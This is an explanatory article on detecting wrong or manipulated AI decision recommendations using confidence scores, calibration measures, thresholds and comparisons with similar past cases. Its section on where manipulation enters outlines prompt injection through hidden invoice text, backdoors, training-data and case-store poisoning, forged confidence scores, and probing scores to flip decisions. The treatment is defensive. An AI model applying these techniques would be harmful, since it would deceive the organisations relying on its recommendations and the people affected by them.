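# Detecting manipulated or wrong AI recommendations from confidence scores and similar past cases

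## What the two checks look for

In AI decision support, an AI system recommends a decision that a person or another program then acts on. Insurers use such systems for claims, hospitals for diagnoses, and public bodies for benefit and permit requests. For each case, the system outputs a recommendation, such as approve, deny or the name of a disease. Organisations often use two checks to catch bad recommendations before anyone acts on them. One looks for an odd confidence score, which is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that its recommendation is right. The other looks for a recommendation that doesn't match similar cases in the case store, the record of past cases with their facts and outcomes. Either check can flag a doubtful recommendation for review.

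The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests that a language-model platform return confidence scores with its answers, and that a model for legal queries cite the past cases that influenced an output. Both suggestions are meant to support human oversight by helping a person assess the output. Using the same information to detect wrong or tampered recommendations is harder, because the check has to flag bad recommendations without also flagging good ones.

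Suppose an insurer's system reads 10,000 claims a day and recommends approving or denying each one. Of these recommendations, 9,498 are correct, 500 are wrong by accident, and 2 are wrong because somebody manipulated them. A real insurer wouldn't know how many were wrong for either reason. It could estimate the number of accidental errors by having experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again, but a sample of a few hundred would almost certainly miss the 2 manipulated recommendations.

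### The reasoning behind each check

A typical classifier computes a number for each possible answer and uses a function called softmax to convert those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The answer with the highest probability becomes the recommendation, and its probability becomes the confidence score. If a claim closely resembles both claims the insurer paid and claims it refused, the two probabilities should be close, say 0.55 and 0.45. On a clear claim they might be 0.98 and 0.02. So a low score should mark the cases the system has trouble classifying.

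People apply the same reasoning to tampering. They expect an altered claim or model to disturb the probabilities and produce a confidence score that is unusually low, unusually high, or poorly calibrated, meaning that it doesn't match how often the system is right at that score. This needs separate evidence, because an attacker may be able to change a recommendation without disturbing the probabilities in these ways.

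There is good evidence that confidence scores help detect accidental mistakes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) compared the top probabilities of trained classifiers' right and wrong answers on test sets. The tasks included classifying handwritten digits, small photographs, film reviews, news topics and parts of speech. Wrong answers tended to have lower scores than right ones, so the scores were useful for ranking cases, but they were poor as literal probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, the classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, and a digit classifier given pure random noise reported 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel left deliberately altered inputs to a separate paper, so their results support using confidence only against accidents.

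The past-case check compares the system's recommendation with staff decisions on similar claims. Suppose the insurer's staff approved 19 of the 20 most similar claims in the case store, but the system recommends denying this one. Either this claim differs from the 20 in some way that matters, or the staff were too generous, or the recommendation is wrong. A reviewer can usually find out which by reading the file.

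Hospital researchers developed this idea for treatment decisions. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2013) tested the hypothesis that a decision unusual for past patients may be due to an error and deserves an alert. One reason for this approach was that the monitoring tools of the time relied on rules that experts had to write in advance. Writing the rules took a long time and they covered little of medicine, whereas hospitals already had stored cases. A related study, *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, groups the method with detecting card fraud and network intrusions, and acknowledges that unusual care may be intended and justified. Similarly, a claim decision that departs from past ones is a reason to look at the file, though some departures will be correct.

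The confidence check uses a number that the model produced, so anyone who controls the model can affect both the recommendation and the number. The past-case check compares the recommendation with records that the model did not write. Tampering with the model does not change those records, provided the insurer stores them separately from the model and does not file the system's own recommendations as past decisions.

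### Error and manipulation

An error is a wrong recommendation that nobody intended. For example, a scanner reads a £1,500 repair bill as £15,000, and the system recommends denying the claim. Manipulation is when someone changes a recommendation on purpose. For example, a claimant hides text in an invoice, a language model treats it as an instruction, and the system recommends approving the claim. Both can produce the same output with the same score, so a reviewer who sees only "approve, 0.97" cannot tell which has happened.

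Security researchers make the same distinction. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. It does not cover inaccuracy caused by design or implementation flaws.

A check's past performance is a better guide to how well it will catch accidental errors than to how well it will catch manipulation. Bad scans and unusual claims occur regardless of the check, so if it caught 70% of last month's errors, it will probably catch a similar share next month, unless the claims or the system change. An attacker, however, can learn that the check exists and choose a manipulation that passes it. *2. Input threats*, part of a guide by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project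 (OWASP), makes this point about checks for unusual inputs. Some unusual inputs are harmless, and some malicious inputs look ordinary. These checks are often ineffective against inputs crafted to fool a classifier, because attackers design them to resemble normal ones.

An attacker who can submit many versions of a claim and see the exact confidence score each time can learn which changes bring the desired answer closer. OWASP therefore advises rounding or hiding scores where users do not need them, though it adds that attackers can still estimate confidence by making small changes and watching whether the answer flips. The insurer can keep the exact score for its own check and show claimants only the decision.

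### Where manipulation enters

Manipulation can enter an AI recommendation at four places: the input, the training data or model, the case store, and the reported score.

In an input attack, the attacker changes only the claim, so the model and its recommendations for the day's other claims stay the same. OWASP distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker alters the data slightly so that the model misreads it, from prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads.

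An attacker who reaches the training data or the model can change how the system treats every future claim, or only a chosen few. The narrower attack is a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces the attacker's output when a trigger appears in the input. OWASP warns in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* that a backdoor may leave behaviour unchanged until the trigger appears, which makes it hard to find by testing. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the attacker must both plant the pattern during training and present it again later. An insurer that trains only on its own files gives attackers fewer openings than one that buys a model built on public data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five partner agencies, including the US National Security Agency, estimate that buying enough expired web domains to poison many large public datasets costs roughly $1,000, and in some cases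 $60.

The case store matters because many systems retrieve past cases and give them to the model as it works. OWASP's *1. General controls* lists this augmentation data among the assets an organisation has to protect, along with training data, the model, its input and its output. According to the *Critical AI Security Guidelines*, tampering with this data can lead a model to give misleading or dangerous outputs. In the insurer's system, a batch of false records showing that the company paid a certain type of claim could push the recommendation towards approve. The past-case check would then support that recommendation, because it would find plenty of similar claims that ended the same way.

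The reported score is the easiest of the four to overlook. Ordinary software carries it from the model to the check, and someone with access to that software can replace a 0.52 with a 0.95 without touching the model. The confidence check then runs correctly, but on a false score. RAND, the research organisation, lists output integrity attacks among the threats that encrypting data sent between models and applications helps to address. Encryption will not help if the attacker controls the program at either end, but the insurer can also rerun a sample of claims on a trusted copy of the model and compare the scores.

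### Confidence shifts as a symptom of poisoned data

The security company Group-IB lists "calibration shift" among ten symptoms of poisoned training data. The term means that confidence scores are often unexpectedly high or low compared with the model's previous release. Group-IB gives no measurements of how often poisoning causes such a shift, or how often a routine update does.

Official guidance is more general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell operators to monitor accuracy, inputs and outputs, but do not mention confidence scores. As a rule of thumb, they say slow change more likely means drift, the natural movement of incoming data away from the training data, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means an attack. The rule is rough, because one cause of drift they list, a data feed switching from miles to kilometres, would produce a sudden change.

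OWASP calls unusually high confidence a "weak indicator" of misuse that should not block an output by itself. Its example is a privacy attack, in which the attacker tries to discover whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such an attack doesn't change any recommendations, so the example gives little support to the idea that an unusual confidence score reveals a manipulated recommendation.

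Most of this advice also concerns shifts across many cases, which would not reveal the insurer's two manipulated claims. With two options, the winning score lies between 0.5 and 1. Even if an attacker moved both claims' scores from one end of that range to the other, the day's average would change by only 0.0001. Monitoring averages can reveal poisoning that affects thousands of claims, but the insurer needs to check each claim individually to find two.

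### Measuring a check

The measures for such a check all come from counting flags. Suppose a check of either kind on the insurer's system gives these results on one day. The counts, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| | Errors | Manipulated | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 1 | 475 | 826 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 1 | 9,023 | 9,174 |
| All | 500 | 2 | 9,498 | 10,000 |

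The true-positive rate is the share of bad recommendations that the check flags. Here it is 70% for errors (350 out of 500) and 50% for manipulation (1 out of 2). The false-positive rate is the share of sound recommendations that the check flags. Here it is 5% (475 out of 9,498).

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and it depends on what the insurer is looking for. Of the 826 flags, 350 are errors, so the precision for finding errors is about 42%. Only 1 flag is a case of manipulation, which makes the precision for finding manipulation about 0.1%, since the 350 errors then count as false alarms too. Most of that gap comes from the base rate, which is how common the bad cases are before any check runs. It is 5% for errors and 0.02% for manipulation.

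Accuracy is a poor measure here because 94.98% of the recommendations are sound. A check that never flags anything would be 94.98% accurate but miss every manipulated or wrong recommendation. Hendrycks and Gimpel reject accuracy for comparing detectors for the same reason.

All the rates in the table also depend on a threshold. A check normally produces a degree of suspicion, such as 1 minus the confidence score, or the share of similar past claims that had the opposite outcome. The insurer sets the threshold at which a recommendation is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad recommendations but also flags more sound ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the check ranks errors above sound recommendations, without depending on a threshold. Pairing each of the 500 errors with each of the 9,498 sound recommendations gives 4,749,000 pairs.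 AUROC is the share of pairs in which the error has the higher suspicion, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, and bad recommendations tend to look safer than sound ones. Accidental errors seldom cause a reversal, but an attacker can cause one by raising the confidence score on false approvals.

A check can have a high AUROC but modest precision. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, the AUROC for finding errors ranged from 0.82 on film reviews to 0.97 on handwritten digits. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on 4.96% of its test images, almost exactly the insurer's error rate, and using confidence to find those errors gave an AUROC of 0.93. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the precision averaged over all true-positive rates, was 43% for the same errors, compared with 5% for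 guessing. An insurer with similar results should still expect a large share of its flags to fall on sound claims.

The numbers for manipulation are much less certain than the numbers for errors. With 500 errors a day, the insurer can measure a true-positive rate fairly closely within a week, if it audits enough claims to find them. With 2 manipulated claims a day, the daily rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the 50% in the table could easily have been 0% or 100%. Waiting for more cases takes months and counts only the manipulations that somebody discovers, which are likely to be the clumsier ones. Researchers therefore usually test the check on manipulated cases they create, and the rates they obtain apply to the attacks they tried.

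## Getting a confidence score and measuring its calibration

A confidence score of 0.97 can come from several different calculations, some of which need access to the AI system that a customer may not have. Whichever calculation the system uses, people can't know how often recommendations scored 0.97 are correct until they have checked a batch of scored recommendations against known answers.

### Where the score comes from

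Many classifiers already compute a probability for each option. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) describe the main methods in *Beyond Predictions*, a study of how people use AI advice. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, produces the probabilities directly. A random forest combines many decision trees, and its score for an option can be the share of trees that vote for it. A neural network typically gets its probabilities by applying softmax to its final outputs. In each case, the insurer needs the software to return every option's probability, not just the winning option.

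The list can supply two scores besides the highest probability. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. Entropy, the sum of −p × log p over all the options, measures how widely the probability is spread. All three scores rank claims in the same order of doubt when the only options are approve and deny, but they can disagree when there are three or more options. Suppose a diagnostic system gives three diseases probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one patient, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The highest probability is the same for both, but the first diagnosis is more doubtful by margin (0.01 against 0.25) and the second is more doubtful by entropy (1.5 bits against 1.07). Margin and entropy are useful for ranking cases, but calibration applies only to the highest probability, because it is the only one of the three that can be read as a chance of being right.

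A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it knows. If the insurer asks for a one-word answer, its software can read the probabilities of "approve" and "deny" and rescale them to add up to 1. The rescaled score can be high even when the model was very unlikely to write either word. If "approve" has a probability of 0.06, "deny" has 0.02 and other tokens share the remaining 0.92, the rescaled score for "approve" is 0.75. Logging the total before rescaling, here 0.08, makes such cases detectable. This method also requires a provider that supplies token probabilities. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research in which such probabilities shifted with the wording and order of the options, and sometimes favoured a different answer from the one the model would have written.

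The easiest method is to ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage. This works with any language model, including one that the insurer can use only through a chat window. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so it may not match the token probabilities or the model's real accuracy.

The insurer can also run the same claim several times and count how often the answers agree. If 9 out of 10 runs return "approve", the score is 0.9. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one and can't produce a score between 0.9 and 1, so distinguishing 0.98 from 0.99 takes at least 100 runs. The runs also have to vary, because a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score for agreement.

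### Typed decision models

Since September 2026, several companies have sold typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller lists and write no text. An insurer might send a claim with the options "approve", "deny" and "ask for more documents", and get back 0.81, 0.04 and 0.15. The options can change with each request, unlike those of an ordinary classifier. The caller can also ask several separate questions about the same claim at once.

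The first of these products was Jev, which TypeSafe released in mid-September. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), says in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the company trained it with a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, but TypeSafe has not published the details. OpenAI followed within weeks with its Decisions API. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, found it very similar to Jev, with the same three question types: yes/no, a choice between options, and a score. The API uses GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's general models, according to the company's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026). Microsoft announced its own product on 9 October. Jaloza (2026) explains in *Microsoft-Decision-1* that the company further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an existing language model, to score a fixed set of options in a single pass.

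Almeida writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This follows from the output format, since Jev can return only listed options and so can't invent another. It can still choose the wrong option, and an incorrect "deny" is still a valid output.

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers on typed decision models, posted between 19 and 24 September, and found no evidence that the typed format makes recommendations more accurate. Most of the papers didn't test this, because they compared Jev only with language models that wrote out their answers. In the five that examined token probabilities from ordinary models, the typed format had little or no advantage. In the closest comparison, Ren and colleagues trained the same base model both ways. The typed version reached an AUROC of 0.972 and the ordinary one 0.950, and after correction both had an ECE of 0.050. Tang and Zheng did find advantages in speed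 and cost, so an insurer that already has token probabilities may get scores faster and more cheaply from a typed decision model, but shouldn't expect them to be much better.

The names of the options can also affect typed decision models, which is a long-known problem with labels. In one of the reviewed papers, Sun and colleagues swapped the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions. The AUROC of Jev's probabilities fell from 0.815 to 0.581, although every output was still a valid option. An insurer can test for this by running a sample of claims with the original names and again with neutral ones, such as "option A" and "option B", and comparing the results.

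### Comparing scores with known answers

To measure calibration, the insurer needs held-out cases, which are cases not used to train or adjust the system. Models are usually more accurate on their training data than on new cases. Behzad and colleagues' random forest was right on 90% of its training data and 80% of its test data, so confidence scores that matched its training results would have been about ten points too high in use. Related cases should also be kept together, either all in the training data or all in the held-out data. If two claims from the same car crash are split between them, the test can make the model look more accurate than it is.

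The insurer also needs correct answers that don't depend on the system. Staff who re-decide a sample of claims shouldn't see the system's recommendations first. Medical researchers can often get correct answers from a laboratory test. In *AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Trichomonas vaginalis from Routine Gram-Stained Vaginal Smears*, Ortega-Ojeda, Peña-Pedraza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a parasite in microscope images and used a genetic test to determine the correct answers.

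Suppose the insurer's staff have decided 1,000 held-out claims again. The insurer sorts the claims by confidence score into groups, usually called bins. For each bin, it compares the mean confidence with the share of recommendations that were right.

| Claims | Mean confidence | Right | Share right | Gap | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 186 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 14 |
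| 700 | 0.99 | 684 | 0.977 | 0.013 | 16 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that were correct on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here the first two points lie above it, so the system was right more often than its scores implied. The third lies just below it, so the system was overconfident on the claims it scored highest.

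Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share right − mean confidence|

For the insurer, that is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.7 × 0.013, or about 0.025. Confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 2.5 percentage points, which most people would call good. But if the scores in the top bin were right, its 700 claims at 0.99 would contain 7 errors, and they actually contain 16 of the 50, more than twice what the insurer would expect. The gap in that bin looks small because the expected and actual error rates, 1% and 2.3%, are both small.

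The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. At a confidence of 0.99, the squared difference is 0.0001 for a correct recommendation and 0.98 for a wrong one. If every claim in the table has its bin's mean confidence, the insurer's Brier score is 0.046.

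Papers use several versions of the Brier score. Some versions include the probabilities of all the options, and others include only the winning option's probability, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration measures whether the scores match the accuracy of the recommendations on average. Finding errors depends on whether wrong recommendations get lower scores than correct ones. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

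A system that gave every claim a score of 0.95 and was right on 95% of them would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its scores would be useless for finding errors because they would all be the same, so its AUROC would be 0.5. The insurer's system has a worse ECE, 0.025, but an AUROC of about 0.73, because errors are more common among its low scores. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is slightly better for the insurer's system, at 0.046 against 0.0475 for the constant score.

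A system can also rank claims well but be badly calibrated. If we halve every score from a system that ranks claims well, a claim at 0.98 drops to 0.49 and one at 0.60 drops to 0.30. Calibration is then terrible, but the AUROC is unchanged because the claims are still in the same order.

Almeida blurs this distinction when describing Jev as calibrated, writing that "higher confidence means higher accuracy". That statement describes ranking, so it would also be true of the system with halved scores.

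In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) found the difference in real patients' cases. They gave 200 cases of blistering disease in the mouth to two language models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini Pro 3. For each case, the model received a photograph and clinical notes, chose one of four diseases, and gave a probability for each disease. Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

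The two calibration measures favoured different models. Claude had a better Brier score (0.0468 against 0.0558), but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini had a much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251), a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models also reported their confidence as low, moderate or high, with a range of probabilities for each. These counts follow from the published percentages:

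| Stated confidence | Claude: cases | Claude: wrong | Gemini: cases | Gemini: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 2 | 72 | 20 |
| High (80–100%) | 88 | 0 | 128 | 8 |

Claude was badly underconfident. It was right in 98% of the cases where it reported moderate confidence, a label meant for a 50% to 79% chance of being right. This gap raises ECE, but a doctor who reviewed only Claude's 18 low-confidence cases would have found 14 of its 16 mistakes. Gemini's confidence was closer to its real accuracy, but 8 of its 28 mistakes had the highest confidence label. The AUROC for finding errors, calculated from this table, is about 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. Someone who compared them on ECE alone would choose Gemini, even though its confidence is worse at identifying errors.

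Claude was underconfident in the study, whereas Almeida writes that language models tend to be overconfident even when asked for an estimate. That may often be true, but an insurer shouldn't lower a model's stated percentages by some standard amount without first measuring their calibration.

### How many bins and how many cases

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose the insurer in the 1,000-claim example had put the top two groups into one bin. The system was underconfident on one group and overconfident on the other, so the two gaps would mostly cancel, and ECE would fall from 0.025 to 0.013. With a single bin for all 1,000 claims, ECE would be 0.007, even though the system is the same. Wide bins are especially misleading when most scores are close to 1, since a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 mixes claims whose scores imply a 10% error rate with claims whose scores imply almost no errors.

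Narrow bins tend to inflate ECE because each contains few cases. If a bin has 25 claims and the true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy will often be 5 or 6 points off by chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these errors add up instead of cancelling out. Even a perfectly calibrated system will therefore have an ECE above zero on a small sample.

Ortega-Ojeda and colleagues' results show how uncertain an estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) can be. They measured an ECE of 0.023 on 380 images, using 15 bins of equal width. They then resampled the images 300 times with replacement and recalculated the ECE each time, which gave a 95% interval of 0.022 to 0.058. The reported value is near the bottom of this interval, as expected, because resampling adds random gaps between confidence and accuracy. The largest gap in any single bin was 0.235, with a wider interval of 0.148 to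 0.521.

It is better to choose the bins before looking at the results and to publish the number of cases in each. Putting the same number of cases in each bin prevents some from being nearly empty. Any report should give the top bin its own line, since it usually contains the recommendations that nobody will review.

Confirming that a high confidence score is accurate takes many cases. Suppose the insurer checks 300 claims with a score of 0.99 and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 error-free claims are just enough to rule out an error rate above 1% at the usual 95% standard. If the insurer finds one error, it needs about 470 claims. For a score of 0.999, it would need about 3,000 error-free claims.

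The same arithmetic can show that a score is wrong. With 16 errors in 700 claims, the true error rate in the top bin is probably between 1.4% and 3.7%. A score of 0.99 implies an error rate of 1%, which is below that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

A simple random sample may leave too few claims in the smaller bins. In the example, one claim in ten has a score near 0.70, so a sample of 430 would contain about 300 claims from the top bin but 43 from the bottom one. The insurer can sample more heavily from the small bins, as long as it weights each bin by its true share of all claims when it calculates ECE.

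### Correcting the scores

When scores are consistently too high or too low, the insurer can often correct them without retraining the model. The usual method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, T, before softmax. A T above 1 lowers confidence by pulling the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 does the opposite.

To find T, the insurer tries different values on a set of claims with known answers. It keeps the value that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall, usually by minimising the average of −log(probability of the correct answer). It then measures calibration on other claims, because the claims used to choose T would make calibration look better than it is. Ortega-Ojeda and colleagues used a T of 0.60, which raised their model's scores. With two options, that turns 0.70 into 0.80 and 0.90 into 0.975.

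The method also works on probabilities without the raw numbers, since their logarithms serve the same purpose, but rounding causes problems. Willison asked OpenAI's service whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0. That was correct, but zero has no logarithm, and no temperature can change it. Jev's probabilities have only two decimals, so a 1.00 might stand for 0.996 or 0.9999.

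A single value of T can't correct every pattern. In the 1,000-claim example, the lowest bin needs a T of about 0.61 to raise 0.70 to 0.80, while the top bin needs about 1.22 to lower 0.99 to 0.977. A T of 1.22 would also lower the lowest bin from 0.70 to 0.67, further from the truth. Isotonic regression, which Tang and Zheng mention as another standard tool, could adjust each bin separately because it can fit any curve that never falls as confidence rises. It needs more cases than fitting a single T, because the curve can also fit random variation in the sample.

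Neither method will find the 16 errors in the top bin. They have the same score as the 684 correct recommendations in that bin, and any correction based on the score alone changes all 700 scores equally. With two options, temperature scaling never changes the order of the claims, so the AUROC stays the same. Correction brings a score of 0.99 closer to the actual accuracy, which helps with [choosing a threshold](#), but detecting errors better requires a better score or a different check.

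### Measuring again for each model and workload

Good calibration on one kind of case doesn't guarantee it on another. Tang and Zheng found this repeatedly with Jev. Rafe and Das used Jev to code road-crash reports and compared its probabilities with 2,416 human judgments. On average, Jev gave a 4.8% probability that a feature was present, whereas people found it 2.7% of the time. Correcting the scores reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. On a task about empathy, Ibrahim and Zaki found that Jev was highly confident but did little better than a guess based on how common each answer was. Rao and Callison-Burch used Jev to grade answers against a list of criteria. Its confidence detected errors with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 on most of the graded sets and no better than chance on one.

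A correction fitted on one set of cases may not work on others either. Li and colleagues fitted temperatures for Jev on small pilot sets. The best temperatures differed widely between workloads, and some worked poorly even on new cases from the same workload. All this evidence comes from the first nine days after Jev's release, and essentially from one version, so the exact numbers may change.

Pooling several workloads can hide miscalibration on individual ones. Guo and colleagues tested Jev on a collection of benchmarks for detecting misbehaviour by AI systems. Its ECE was 0.047 on all the cases combined, but the median ECE across the individual benchmarks was 0.168. Suppose the insurer's system has a mean confidence of 0.90 on both motor and home claims, but is right on 85% of the motor claims and 95% of the home claims. With equal numbers of each, the pooled gap between confidence and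 accuracy is zero, even though each type is off by five points. The insurer should therefore measure calibration separately for each type of claim that is common enough to give a useful sample.

Calibration can change even when only the mix of cases changes. Abou-Bakr and colleagues used 50 cases of each of four diseases, but the disease that caused most of the errors is rarer than that in practice. When they recalculated the results with that disease at a more realistic 5% of cases, Claude's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.8% and Gemini's from 86.0% to 94.0%. A confidence score that matched accuracy in the study would have been too low in a clinic with the more realistic mix.

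Calibration also depends on how the question is worded. In a simulation of how a population would respond, Li found that Jev's probabilities were much better calibrated when the software asked about each option separately and rescaled the answers than when it asked for a choice between them. So the insurer should settle the options and their wording before it measures calibration.

New versions can arrive quickly. Microsoft (2026) released Microsoft-Decision-1.1 on 18 November, less than six weeks after the original. Microsoft replaced the underlying Qwen model with Gemma 4 26B A4 and reported better calibration. Even an improvement changes what a score means. If the old version was right on 95% of the claims it scored at 0.90, and the new one is right on 90%, a rule that accepts recommendations scored at 0.90 lets through twice as many errors at that score. The insurer can prepare by keeping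 its held-out claims, recording which version produced each score, and running the held-out claims through the new version before switching.

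## Setting a confidence threshold to catch ordinary errors

The simplest way to use a confidence score is to pick a threshold, accept every recommendation that scores at or above it, and review the rest. Coverage is the share of recommendations that the insurer accepts without review. The error rate, which researchers often call risk, is the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if higher-scoring recommendations are more likely to be correct.

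The 1,000 claims that the insurer's staff decided again contained 50 errors. Three possible policies give these results:

| Threshold | Sent to review | Errors caught | Flags that are right | Coverage | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 100% | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 90% | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 34 | 11% | 70% | 2.3% |

Plotting the last two columns, with coverage on the horizontal axis, gives a risk-coverage curve. A useless score would give a flat curve at 5%, because reviewing 300 claims at random would catch about 15 errors and leave the error rate among the rest unchanged. The threshold of 0.95 catches 34 errors, more than twice as many, but the other 266 flagged claims are fine. Raising the threshold also yields fewer errors per extra review. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 200 reviews and finds 14 more errors, so only 7% of the additional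 flagged claims are errors.

### Choosing where to set it

Many organisations will start with a threshold based on the number of cases their staff can review. An insurer that knows what its mistakes cost can calculate the threshold instead. Suppose a review costs £10 and always finds the error, and a wrong decision costs £200. A review is worth paying for when the chance of an error is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, so the threshold should be 0.95. This only works if the scores are roughly calibrated. In the example, claims scored at 0.90 are wrong 7% of the time, so reviewing one saves £14 on average, which is more than the £10 it costs. Claims scored at 0.99 are wrong 2.3% of the time, so reviewing one saves only £4.60.

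A threshold may look good on a small sample by luck. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, using two AI models. Jev, a typed decision model, judged which of two answers to a question was better and passed its low-confidence cases to GPT-6 Astra, a slower and much more expensive OpenAI model. The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that kept the pair's accuracy within two percentage points of GPT-6 Astra's.

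The obvious rule is to run both models on some labelled cases and take the lowest threshold that meets the target. Li and colleagues compared it with a stricter rule. Each labelled case counts +1 if the pair is right and GPT-6 alone is wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. With *d* as the average of these values, *s* as their standard deviation and *n* as the number of cases, the threshold passes only if

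*d* − 1.645 × *s* ÷ √*n* ≥ −0.02

The subtracted term allows for chance variation in the sample. On one set of 100 cases, a threshold of 0.90 lost exactly two points, so it passed the rule without this term. Its lower bound was a loss of 4.3 points, so the stricter rule gave a threshold of 0.95 instead. With about 100 labelled cases, the stricter rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

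The sample also needs enough difficult cases. With a different second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the obvious rule gave a threshold of 0.70 from 96 cases, only 32 of which came from the harder of two benchmarks. On new cases from that benchmark, the pair was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone. An insurer whose difficult claims are mostly about flood damage should include plenty of flood claims in its sample or set a separate threshold for them.

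### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold that guarantees a limit on mistakes, even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. The insurer first chooses a tolerance, say that at most 2% of all claims may be both accepted and wrong. It then takes a calibration set, a sample of claims with known answers, and scores each claim 0 if the recommendation was right or the recommendation's confidence score if it was wrong, so confident mistakes get the highest numbers.

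With 1,000 calibration claims, a 2% tolerance allows 19 mistakes above the threshold. If the insurer accepts only claims scored above 0.90, 16 mistakes get through, which is within the limit. If it also accepts the claims scored at 0.90, the total rises to 30, which is too many. So it accepts the 700 claims scored at 0.99 and reviews the rest.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new claim together with the 1,000 old ones. If it comes from the same source, it is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places. It can be a mistake above the threshold only if it lands in one of the top 20, and 20 ÷ 1,001 is just under 2%. The limit is 19 rather than 20 because the new claim could be the twentieth.

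The guarantee only limits wrongly accepted claims as a share of all claims, which is 1.6% here. The error rate among accepted claims is higher, at 2.3%. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the insurer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. A tight tolerance may leave no claims to accept. At a 1% tolerance, the insurer can accept at most 9 mistakes, but 16 mistakes have a score of 0.99. If all 700 top claims have exactly that score, every claim goes to review.

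Most importantly, future claims have to resemble the calibration claims. A storm, a new type of policy or a change of repair firms can make them differ, and so can an attacker who designs a claim to get past the threshold. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that cases arrive independently from one unchanging source and that the human reviewer is always right, but neither assumption will be quite true for an insurer.

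Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 system, CARE, deals with two further problems that arise when a model learns from its reviewers. People mostly review uncertain cases, so the reviewed cases differ from typical future cases. Each update also changes the model's scores, which makes the old threshold unreliable. CARE weights past reviews by their relevance to the current case and recalibrates as the model changes. On four datasets covering language, vision, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the methods they compared it with.

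### A threshold on emergency diagnoses

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) provides some of the best evidence for thresholds, from a study of emergency patients. The researchers built Decision2Care, a system that uses Jev to choose tests and make a diagnosis, and ran it on the records of 546 past admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. After each diagnosis, the system had Jev give one confidence score. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.70 to keep about half the cases.

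Decision2Care got 71 diagnoses wrong. Flagging the 277 cases below the threshold caught 67 of these errors, while flagging 277 cases at random would have caught about 36. About 24% of the flagged diagnoses were wrong. Of the 269 diagnoses above the threshold, 265 (98.5%) were right. The AUROC for finding errors was 0.83. A rival method, which ran a language model five times on each case and measured how often the answers agreed, had AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the model. Running it on all the cases cost between $103 and $399, compared with $1.31 for Decision2Care.

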